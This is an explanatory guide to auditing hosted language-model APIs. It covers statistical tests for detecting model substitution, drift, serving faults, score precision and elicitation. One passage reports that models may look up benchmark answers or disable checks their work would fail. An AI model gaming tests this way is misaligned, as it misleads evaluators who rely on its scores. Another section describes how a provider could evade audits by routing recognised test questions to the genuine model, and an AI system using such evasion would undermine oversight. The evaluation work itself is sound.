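The provider's data terms affect the risk that it will reuse the test questions. Google uses content from the free tier of its Gemini API to improve its products, but not content from the paid tier, so paying is sensible even when the free allowance would cover the test. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, though some eligible customers can arrange zero retention. Shorter retention gives the company less opportunity to reuse the questions, but an outsider can't check whether it has deleted them.

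The evaluator can limit the damage by using only part of her collection at a time. If she divides 500 questions into five sets of 100 and uses one set for each new model, she tests each model on questions that its developer hasn't received from her. The smaller sets give less precise results. For a model that gets half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 500 questions and about 10 with 100.

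She could also mix old questions with new ones of similar difficulty. If a later model does much better on the old ones, it may have memorised them, or the developer may have fixed those particular errors. This check works only if the two groups are equally hard, which she can test by giving both to a model released before she sent any of the questions.

The correct answers need more protection than the questions. Many evaluators use a second model to grade free-text answers, and the grading request often includes the correct answer. If the company being tested runs the grader, it receives the correct answers along with the questions. An evaluator can avoid this by running a grader with public weights on her own machines.

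### Free credits from developers

Anthropic gives new users a little free credit and says that academic and research discounts may be available. Some developers also give testers larger credits. Without this help, a student or small nonprofit may be unable to run a $5,000 test, and testing several models can cost much more. A rule against all credits would leave much of the testing to organisations with large budgets, some of which already have commercial ties to developers.

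A developer that gives API credits to a particular evaluator knows which account to watch. The evaluator may also feel the same pressure to be lenient as an invited tester, because she could lose the credits. Credits available to every applicant under published rules seem less worrying than those a company grants case by case and can withdraw after a bad result.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and call for urgent work on payment models that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The same approach makes sense for API testing, even though it isn't a full audit. An evaluator can say who paid for each test, seek money from foundations or readers, and repeat a random part of any sponsored test from an account she pays for herself. If the results match, the sponsored account probably didn't get a better model. Matching results can't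 show whether she chose easier questions or held back an embarrassing result, so it also helps to publish her test plan before accepting any sponsored credits.

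## Checking which model is answering

Every API reply includes a model name, but the provider writes it, so it shows only which model the provider claims to have served. Asking the model is not much more reliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several models questions such as "Who are you?" 500 times each. The models named at most a family and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. They answered questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama usually changed the name they gave.

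The evaluator therefore has to compare the endpoint's answers with answers from somewhere else. If the developer has published the weights, she can run her own copy of the model, called a reference deployment. For a closed model such as Claude Opus 5, she has no copy she can trust, so she can compare the endpoint's answers only with its earlier answers, with those she gets through a second account (as in "Buying access without special treatment") or with those from another company that resells the model.

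| Endpoint compared with | What a clear difference shows | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A reference deployment | The endpoint doesn't serve the published model the way the evaluator runs it | Whether the provider substitutes another model rarely, or only when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Its own past | Something in the service changed between the two dates | Whether it served the advertised model on either date |
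| Another account | The two accounts got different service | Whether both got a substitute |
| Another reseller | At least one of the two serves the model differently from the developer's standard version, or the two use different settings | Whether both serve the same altered version |

An evaluator needs a reference deployment to test whether the model answering is the one advertised, and many evaluators can't run one because the largest open models need expensive hardware. None of these comparisons is needed when a provider announces a switch, as Anthropic does with the fallback for Claude Fable 5 (see "Scoring refusals and answers from a substitute model").

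### Comparing two sets of answers

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, one mismatched answer doesn't show that a different model is answering. Cai and colleagues tried to remove this randomness by always taking the top-scoring token. Even then, across 100 questions, the answers from their own copies of two models never exactly matched those from commercial APIs. The evaluator therefore has to compare sets of answers and judge whether they could plausibly have come from the same model.

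Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a standard way to check which model is answering. In their main experiments, they took 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. They collected 250 continuations from each source, an average of ten per passage.

The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are, called a kernel. Gao and colleagues line up two continuations of the same passage and count the positions at which both have the same token. Many APIs return plain text without marking the tokens, in which case the test counts matching characters. If k(a, b) is this count, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the reference and the endpoint is:

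MMD = average k(reference, reference) + average k(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × average k(reference, endpoint)

Suppose two continuations from the reference match at 12 positions on average, two from the endpoint also match at 12, and one from the reference and one from the endpoint match at only 9. The MMD is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sources served the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

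Even if both sets of answers came from the same model, the MMD would rarely be exactly zero, because samples vary by chance. A permutation test shows how large an MMD chance alone could produce. The evaluator pools the answers to each passage, divides them at random into two groups, and calculates the MMD again. She repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If only three of the random divisions give an MMD at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.003, and she can reasonably conclude that the sources differ.

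In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked copies. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference, and a watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to mark text as its own. When one model was completely swapped for another, the test always detected the change unless both models came from the Llama family, where power fell to about 75% for some pairs.

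Cai and colleagues later found that the same test did less well on subtle changes, with less than 20% power against 8-bit quantized copies of smaller models. A provider that saves money by serving such copies may well escape detection.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies ran for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted either of two common levels of precision, and flagged an endpoint only if repeated tests rejected both at least half the time. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but he did the work at Stanford, and Together didn't see the results before publication.

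A failed test doesn't mean that the provider served a worse model. On a set of programming tasks, the MMD between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. Even a trivial difference in output can cause a failure. In a later study, the same test flagged a version of Mistral 7B served by Hugging Face every time because its answers lacked the leading space. When the researchers restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%.

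### Using one answer per question

In that later study, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu, Ye and colleagues sent each question only once and took the questions from real conversations with ChatGPT. They did this because the MMD test's repeated questions can reveal that an evaluator is asking them.

The evaluator sends 100 questions to the endpoint and gets one answer to each. For comparison, she has her own copy of the model answer each question 100 times. She then scores every answer from both sources. At each position in an answer, her copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable, and she records the rank of the token the answer used. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer with many unlikely tokens scores high.

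Next she compares the score of the endpoint's answer with the scores of the 100 reference answers to the same question. If it is higher than 30 of them, the answer's position r is 0.30. She breaks ties at random. For an honest endpoint, r should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1, for example, would mean that the endpoint often uses words to which her copy assigns low probability.

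The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the positions are from an even spread. With the n positions sorted from lowest to highest, it calculates:

ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum over i of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²

Here (2i − 1)/(2n) is where the i-th position would be if the n positions were evenly spaced. A large ω² suggests a different model or different settings.

Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power over all shares of substituted answers, from none to all. The rank test averaged 39% against a 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B, compared with 21% for the MMD test. Against 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, the rank test averaged about 5%, no better than its false alarm rate. On live endpoints, it detected a difference in Llama 3.2 3B as served by Nebius and Novita in more than 95% of trials. The test can't show whether quantization, other software or a setting caused the difference.

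### Why mixing hides a substitute

A provider doesn't have to replace a model completely. It could answer most requests with the advertised model and send the rest to a cheaper one. Let P stand for the advertised model's answers, A for the substitute's, and q for the share that comes from the substitute. The endpoint then returns the mixture (1 − q)P + qA. Its average behaviour moves only a fraction q of the way from P towards A, and because the MMD is a squared distance:

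MMD(P, mixture) = q² × MMD(P, A)

*AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to a model's choice of tools. Suppose the advertised model chooses web search over a calculator 70% of the time and the substitute does so 40% of the time. If the substitute answers 10% of requests, the endpoint chooses web search 67% of the time. The gap from the advertised model shrinks from 30 percentage points to 3. Because the signal is proportional to the square of the gap, it falls to 1% of what full substitution would produce. If the substitute answers 20% of requests, the signal is 4% of that level.

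When two sources are nearly the same, the random error in the estimated MMD is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers. To detect a substitute model behind 10% of answers as reliably as a complete swap, the evaluator needs about 100 times as many answers, or 25,000 instead of 250. At the prices Gao and colleagues paid, this might cost less than $100. But such a sensitive test would also flag endpoints that serve the correct model, for differences as small as a missing space.

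Experimental results match the arithmetic. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from two large Llama models with answers from their 8-bit copies. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, the MMD test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an endpoint serving only the original model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, proposes looking for individual strange answers instead of a shift in the average. The evaluator runs each answer through their own copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each token was, which is −log p if the copy gave that token probability p. They then subtract the average surprise expected at that point under the copy's probabilities. They add up these differences over the whole answer and divide the sum by its expected standard deviation to get a score z. An answer from the advertised model will usually have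 a z between −2 and 2.

Honest providers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions, which tend to shift the scores of all answers together. The method therefore adjusts the temperature in its own calculation until the scores centre on zero, then counts the answers whose z is still above 3. It flags the endpoint if the count exceeds what 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would normally produce. The number of extra strange answers is proportional to q, so a 10% mix leaves about 10% of the signal.

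The company tested this on 26 apparently honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, and none had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers replaced, the method had at least 69% power in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. The company's own versions of the MMD and rank tests, given the same allowance for honest variation, had zero power against a 10% mix in short answers.

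*API-TAIL* also reports a failure on a realistic form of cheating, replacing an advertised model with its predecessor. When Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier release of the same size, supplied 10% of the answers under ordinary user settings, the test's power was 69% if the answers came from one outside host and zero if they came from the developer's own platform. The mixtures were artificial, and the company compared its own method with rivals that it had adapted itself. The results are promising, but an independent group should repeat them before anyone accuses a provider on this basis.

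### What a determined provider can do

Cai and colleagues examined other ways a provider could avoid detection. It could recognise benchmark questions, send only those to the genuine model, and use a cheaper one for everything else. This is harder when the questions are natural and new to the provider, which is one reason to prefer the rank test's approach. A provider could also stop returning log-probabilities, or conceal the temperature it uses so that a low score could come from either the temperature or a substitute model.

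Quantization is the simplest tactic and can be hard to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the original models' text from that of 8-bit quantized copies, but the classifiers were right only about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The same type of classifier told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

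If the provider uses such a copy, it barely affects an evaluator who only wants to know how well the endpoint does on MMLU. But her published result names the wrong model, and the copy may do worse on tasks she didn't try.

Stronger checks require the provider's help. Some recent chips can run a model in a sealed area and certify which software and weights are inside. In a test by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, running the model this way reduced tokens processed per second by less than 3%. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes the MMD and rank tests from checks in which the provider and evaluator share a seed, the number that determines the random choices during generation. A shared seed lets the evaluator try to reproduce a particular answer instead of comparing averages.

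Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, check which model is answering by using the short summaries of reasoning that some models show to users. Before the service launches, a trusted auditor gives each model a secret list of tokens and trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries use those tokens more often. Later, the auditor counts the listed tokens in a summary and compares the count with that model's usual count. Zhang and colleagues report that this reliably detects a substitute from another model family or of another size, with few false alarms. But the method checks only the summary, so it could miss a provider that generates the summary with one model and the answer with another. An ordinary customer can't set this up, because the provider has to give the auditor access first.

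### Watching an endpoint over time

An evaluator doesn't need the weights to find out whether an endpoint has changed. One way is to repeat a benchmark, but this is expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method that uses the log-probabilities some APIs return.

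They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary a little even when nothing has changed, partly because the other requests on the same chip affect the calculation. The method therefore averages each token's log-probability over several requests before and after a given time. If a_i and b_i are the two averages for token i, and there are n tokens, the statistic is:

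S = (1/n) × the sum over i of |a_i − b_i|

A permutation test like the one for the MMD shows whether S is larger than chance would produce. In experiments on small open models, the method could detect a single step of retraining. At GPT-4.1's prices, testing an endpoint every hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

Chauvin and colleagues used it to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They compared neighbouring periods of 24 hourly requests and set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. They found 37 suspected changes, about 0.86 a year for each endpoint, and all but three affected open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, although small changes could have fallen below the threshold.

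No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so a suspected change doesn't by itself show that a provider broke a promise. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the way the tokens were written changed.

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities ("What the API withholds and when more access is needed" explains why providers restrict them). A provider can also block the method unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests that came through OpenRouter, so the one-token test stopped working on those requests.

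Much of the same team has since developed a method that doesn't need log-probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely reply. At a low temperature, even a slight change in the model noticeably shifts how often each token appears. Suppose an update raises one of the two tied scores by 0.1. At temperature 1, that token would go from appearing 50% of the time to 52.5%, which is hard to notice. At temperature 0.1, it would go from 50% to 73%.

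The new method costs about a thirtieth as much as existing methods that use only output text, and border inputs were easy to find for most endpoints tested. But it seems to need a working temperature setting, so it may be of little use for Claude Sonnet 5.

### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Many customers care more about whether an endpoint is as accurate as the original model than whether it is identical to it. On 4 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that measures this accuracy for open-weight models. Artificial Analysis runs its own copy of each model with the developer's recommended settings and reports each provider's score as a percentage of that copy's score. The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* describes three equally weighted evaluations.

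| Evaluation | What the model does | Questions | Repeats | Answers per endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4-500 | Calls software tools correctly | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| HLE-250 | Answers very hard academic questions | 250 | 10 | 2,500 |
| AA-LCR-25 | Reasons across long documents of about 100,000 tokens in total | 25 | 10 | 250 |

Suppose an endpoint gets 22% of the tool-calling tasks right and the reference gets 37%. The endpoint's score on that part is 59% of the reference's. If it matches the reference on the other two parts, its index is (59 + 100 + 100)/3, or about 86%.

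Artificial Analysis calculates a 95% confidence interval from the variation between repeats, including the variation in its own reference runs. It treats an endpoint as matching the reference if the interval includes 100%. A match can therefore mean that the endpoint is equally accurate or that the measurement was too imprecise to show a difference. The tool-calling part has only three repeats, so the standard error has to be multiplied by 4.3, compared with 2.3 for ten repeats. The intervals also don't show how much the result would change with different questions, which could matter for a set of 25. Version 1.1, launched on 9 November 2026, has narrower intervals for the long-document part.

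The first results covered three models:

- GLM-5.2: the endpoints with the tightest limits on answer length scored half the reference or less on the hard academic questions, because the limit cut the model off before it had finished reasoning.
- gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI: some endpoints got 22% on tool calling while the reference got 37%. Providers use different software to read and format tool calls. Some endpoints also produced far less reasoning at the same setting.
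- DeepSeek V4 Pro: most endpoints matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own scored slightly above it.

Artificial Analysis attributes the low scores of some GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b endpoints to configuration, though an evaluator who saw only the scores might have suspected a cheaper model. A customer can check some of its explanations by looking at how many tokens each answer used and whether the reply reports that it stopped at a limit. The lowest-scoring endpoints for those two models produced about half as many tokens as the reference.

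This method is the most useful for choosing a provider, but it is hard for others to repeat because the published reference set-ups each use eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Artificial Analysis publishes the software versions and main settings, so anyone with the hardware can try. The scores also apply only to the date of the test, since a provider can change its configuration the next day.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

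Drift is a change over time in what an endpoint returns under the same name. The best-known dispute about it began when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The first draft reported that accuracy in judging whether particular numbers were prime had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and that the share of programming answers that ran without editing had fallen from 52% to 10%. Many users took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse.

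Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had measured behaviour, not ability. All the numbers in the first draft's test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score 0%, though neither could tell primes from other numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that weren't prime, they found that the March version tended to guess "prime" and the June version "not prime". In the programming test, the June version had added formatting marks around its code that stopped it from running directly, but a user could delete them.

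After the reply, Chen and colleagues added non-prime numbers to the test in a revised paper, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. That is also a change in behaviour, and a different prompt might have recovered some of the accuracy.

The study was good evidence that the answers had changed but weak evidence that the model had become less capable. Customers whose programs depended on the old format still had a problem. The study also wasn't evidence of a secret change, because the two versions were openly different, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out.

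### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, blamed faults in how the company served its models. It said that Anthropic never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. From 25 August, a configuration error made some servers occasionally produce very unlikely tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. Around the same time, an update exposed a fault in the compiler for Google's chips, which disrupted token selection in Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly other models.

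Outsiders would probably have struggled to detect the routing error with an MMD test. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the test has less than 0.01% of the signal it would have if all of them were, and at 16% it has about 2.6%. Even the full signal may have been small, since the misrouted requests still went to Claude Sonnet 4. Outsiders also couldn't have tracked log-probabilities, because Anthropic didn't return them, according to Cai and colleagues.

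The stray characters would have been much easier to find. An evaluator can count Thai characters in English answers without a reference model. If one answer in 300 contained them, a sample of 1,000 answers would have a 96% chance of including at least one. Anthropic said that the stray characters and the compiler fault didn't affect its models on other companies' cloud services, so an evaluator could also have sent the same questions to Anthropic and to Amazon, and might have noticed that only Anthropic's service gave odd answers.

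A benchmark might not have revealed the problem. Anthropic said its own evaluations had missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also said that after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some users would therefore have had consistently bad conversations while others noticed nothing, and a test of single questions could have missed that pattern.

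Even a successful test would not have identified the cause, because three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different models at different times. We know what happened only because Anthropic investigated and published its account, which outsiders can't fully verify.

### When a model is retired

All of these comparisons need an endpoint that still exists. Gao and colleagues collected their samples from endpoints run by the hosting company Anyscale shortly before it closed them in August 2024, so no one can now buy the same access to check those results.

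Because the Llama weights are public, a researcher can still download the models and run the reference deployment, but she can't recreate the software and settings that a provider used in 2024. When a closed model is retired, outsiders can't reproduce either side of the comparison.

Saved answers preserve part of the evidence. Gao and colleagues published a million completions, including some from commercial APIs, so others can apply a better statistical test to them or check the original analysis for errors. Saved answers would also have let critics of the GPT-4 study rescore the code after removing the formatting marks, but they wouldn't have shown how the model would have responded to a fairer set of numbers.

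An evaluator who expects a provider to withdraw a model should therefore collect more data than her current study needs. She could run each question several times and include some questions she has no immediate use for. She should save the exact request, the settings, the date, the token count and any log-probabilities with each answer. If the provider announces a retirement date, she can also run the old model and its replacement on the same questions in the same week.

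## Measuring ability and behaviour from outputs

An evaluator who has saved a few thousand answers still has to work out what they show, because the same model might have answered differently an hour later, a different set of questions might have produced a different score, and a better setup might have let the model do more.

### Why identical requests get different answers

At temperature 0, the software always picks the top-scoring token, so repeating a request should produce the same text every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, tested this by sending Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one came up 78 times.

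All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". Each later token depends on the text before it, so answers that differ in one place tend to differ more as they continue.

The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the steps. If a computer adds 10^20 to 0.1 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 was too small to keep. If it subtracts 10^20 from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The number of requests a chip processes together can change the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one scores higher.

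The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can't see or control. Thinking Machines wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. But in a speed test on a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26, so providers have a reason not to use it.

One answer per question is only a sample of what the model might have said, so the evaluator has to repeat at least some questions to find out how much the answers vary.

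### How precise is a score?

If a model gets a proportion p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error for a score of 80% on 200 questions is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.5 points, either way, from 74.5% to 85.5%. If the evaluator drew many sets of 200 similar questions and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true average.

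This formula works less well for small samples and for scores near 0 or 100%. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives an interval of 74% to 89% for a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The interval extends further below 83% than above it because the score has less room to rise. ISED recommends that evaluators report such an interval for almost all evaluations.

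The uncertainty has two sources, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates. Another set of questions might be easier or harder, and the model's answers to any one question also vary. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is:

Var(average) = (V + W/K)/n

V measures how much the model's chance of being right varies from question to question, and W measures how much the scores of its repeated answers to the same question vary. In Miller's example, the model's chance of being right is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, which gives V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. The table applies these values to four possible tests.

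| Test | Answers to pay for | 95% margin for similar questions | 95% margin for these questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, once each | 200 | 6.9 points | 5.7 points |
| 200 questions, 4 times each | 800 | 4.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 200 questions, 10 times each | 2,000 | 4.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 2,000 questions, once each | 2,000 | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |

Asking 200 questions ten times costs about as much as asking 2,000 questions once, but the margin of error for similar questions is twice as wide. New questions are therefore better value if the evaluator can write them. Repeating questions makes more sense when good ones are scarce, or when she only wants to draw conclusions about the questions she asked. According to NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, common ways of analysing benchmarks can confuse different notions of performance,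 so a report should state whether its margin applies only to the questions asked or also to similar ones.

Some evaluators set the temperature to 0 to reduce the variation between answers. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. A model that gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time at its normal temperature will nearly always choose its more likely answer at temperature 0, so it will score close to 100% on that question. The result varies less but no longer describes what a customer at the normal temperature would see.

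### Comparing models on the same questions

Suppose model A gets 160 of 200 questions right (80%) and model B gets 172 (86%). If the evaluator treats these as two separate scores, the margin of error on the six-point difference is 7.3 points, so she can't rule out that A is just as good as B.

But both models answered the same questions, and many of those questions were probably easy for both. Suppose only B was right on 16 questions, only A on 4, and the two models got the same result on the other 180. The evaluator can score each question +1 if only B was right, −1 if only A was right and 0 otherwise, then calculate the standard error of these differences. The margin of error falls to 4.3 points and the interval for B's lead runs from 1.7 to 10.3 points, so B is probably better.

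Miller calls the gain from pairing "free" because it needs no extra answers. But calculating it requires both models' results on every question, which a reader with only two published percentages doesn't have. This is a good reason for evaluators to publish results question by question.

Comparing more models produces more false alarms. Six models make 15 pairs, so if all six were equally good and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the evaluator would find 0.75 false differences on average. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, so that a difference counts only if its p-value is below 0.05/15, or about 0.003. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) analysed six open models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects and concluded that claims about which model ranks higher hold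 up only if the analysis accounts for both the pairing of results by question and the number of comparisons.

### Related questions

The formulas above assume that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. Our evaluator might write 40 scenarios about mixing medicines and word each one in five ways, for a total of 200 questions. If the outcome depends on what the model knows about the two medicines, it will usually succeed or fail on all five wordings. In the extreme case, where this always happens, she has only 40 independent observations, and the margin on a score of 80% is 12.4 points instead of 5.5.

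The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which treats each scenario as a group and accounts for correlation between results in the same group. Miller found that, for Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, which has 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages. On MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages, it was nearly twice the ordinary one.

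This mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to the 5.5-point margin above, the correct margin would be between about 9 and 14 points. Free software, such as the library described in *evalci* (2026), accounts for pairing, clusters and multiple comparisons.

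### When nothing goes wrong in 1,000 trials

A run of 1,000 clean answers is compatible with a failure rate of 0.3% (see "Choosing which product to test and which claim to check"). If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the highest rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time. That rate is roughly 3/n, or 0.3% when n is 1,000.

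For n = 1,000 this gives the 0.3% bound, which at 10 million such requests a day would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true rate might be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the evaluator would need 30 million answers without a failure, which would cost $675,000 at the 2.25 cents per answer in our first example.

Even the 0.3% bound depends on favourable assumptions. If the evaluator asked 100 questions ten times each and failures depend mainly on the question, the bound is closer to 3%. If the person or program grading the answers catches only 80% of failures, the bound rises to about 0.38%. The bound also applies to real use only if real requests resemble the test questions.

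Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to learn more from a small test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated the probability that each question would produce the bad behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. A question that gets a safe answer in one try may still get a harmful one once in 10,000 tries. Most of the risk often comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of questions is likely to include some with even higher probabilities.

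They found that if the highest probability is written as 10^−x, x shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of questions grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 questions has a probability of 10^−4 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−3, x has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Another fall of a quarter gives 10^−2.25, or about 0.6%, for the worst of 10,000, and one more gives about 2% for the worst of 100,000. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test instead of relying on two.

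Jones and colleagues tried this on model-written questions meant to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they forecast the worst question across sets of various sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. Forecasts like these can alert an evaluator to a problem that a clean test missed, but they are too rough to publish as a failure rate.

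The method also assumes that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, but a determined attacker will change tactics after each refusal. It is hard for a customer to use, too. Jones and colleagues calculated most of the tiny probabilities from log-probabilities, which many APIs don't return. Without them, a customer would have to estimate each probability from repeated answers, and at 10,000 answers to each of 900 questions, she would pay for nine million answers.

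### Why an ability score is a lower bound

A model's score puts a lower bound on its ability, which may be much higher. A model that fails a problem might have solved it with a clearer prompt, more room to reason or a tool such as a calculator. An evaluator who finds that a model completes 20% of a set of hacking exercises has shown that it can do at least those, but she hasn't ruled out that it could do the rest.

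This reasoning holds only if the successes are genuine. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union), warns that models may look up benchmark answers online or disable a check that their work would fail. Either would make the score too high, as would memorising the answers in training.

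A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Someone worried about attackers, who can keep trying, needs the ten-try figure, while a hospital that will act on the first answer needs the single-try figure. Either can appear in a report as "the score", so the evaluator has to explain which one she calculated.

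Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance. It consists mostly of reading failed answers, guessing what went wrong, changing the prompt or settings and trying again. The International Network warns that an evaluator who tunes her prompt on the same questions she uses for her reported results will end up with a prompt that suits those questions unusually well. The Network suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the set for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final result.

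In a small test, this leaves few questions for the final result. A set of 200 would leave about 50, and the margin of error on a score of 80% would grow from 5.5 points to 11. The network accepts that the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with many questions can use a smaller share for tuning.

It also recommends checking early results against the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty setup, but a gap can also mean that the developer tested something customers can't buy, as happened with the released o3. The evaluator therefore shouldn't keep adjusting the setup until the scores match.

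### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to discover the goal and the rules without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so a score of 60% does not mean that it solved 60% of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses on the same semi-private games. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

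| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

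An evaluator who ran only the Standard harness at low effort would have published 17.5% for a model that can score 99.9%. Spending more would not have fixed this, because the adapter runs were cheaper at every effort level. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

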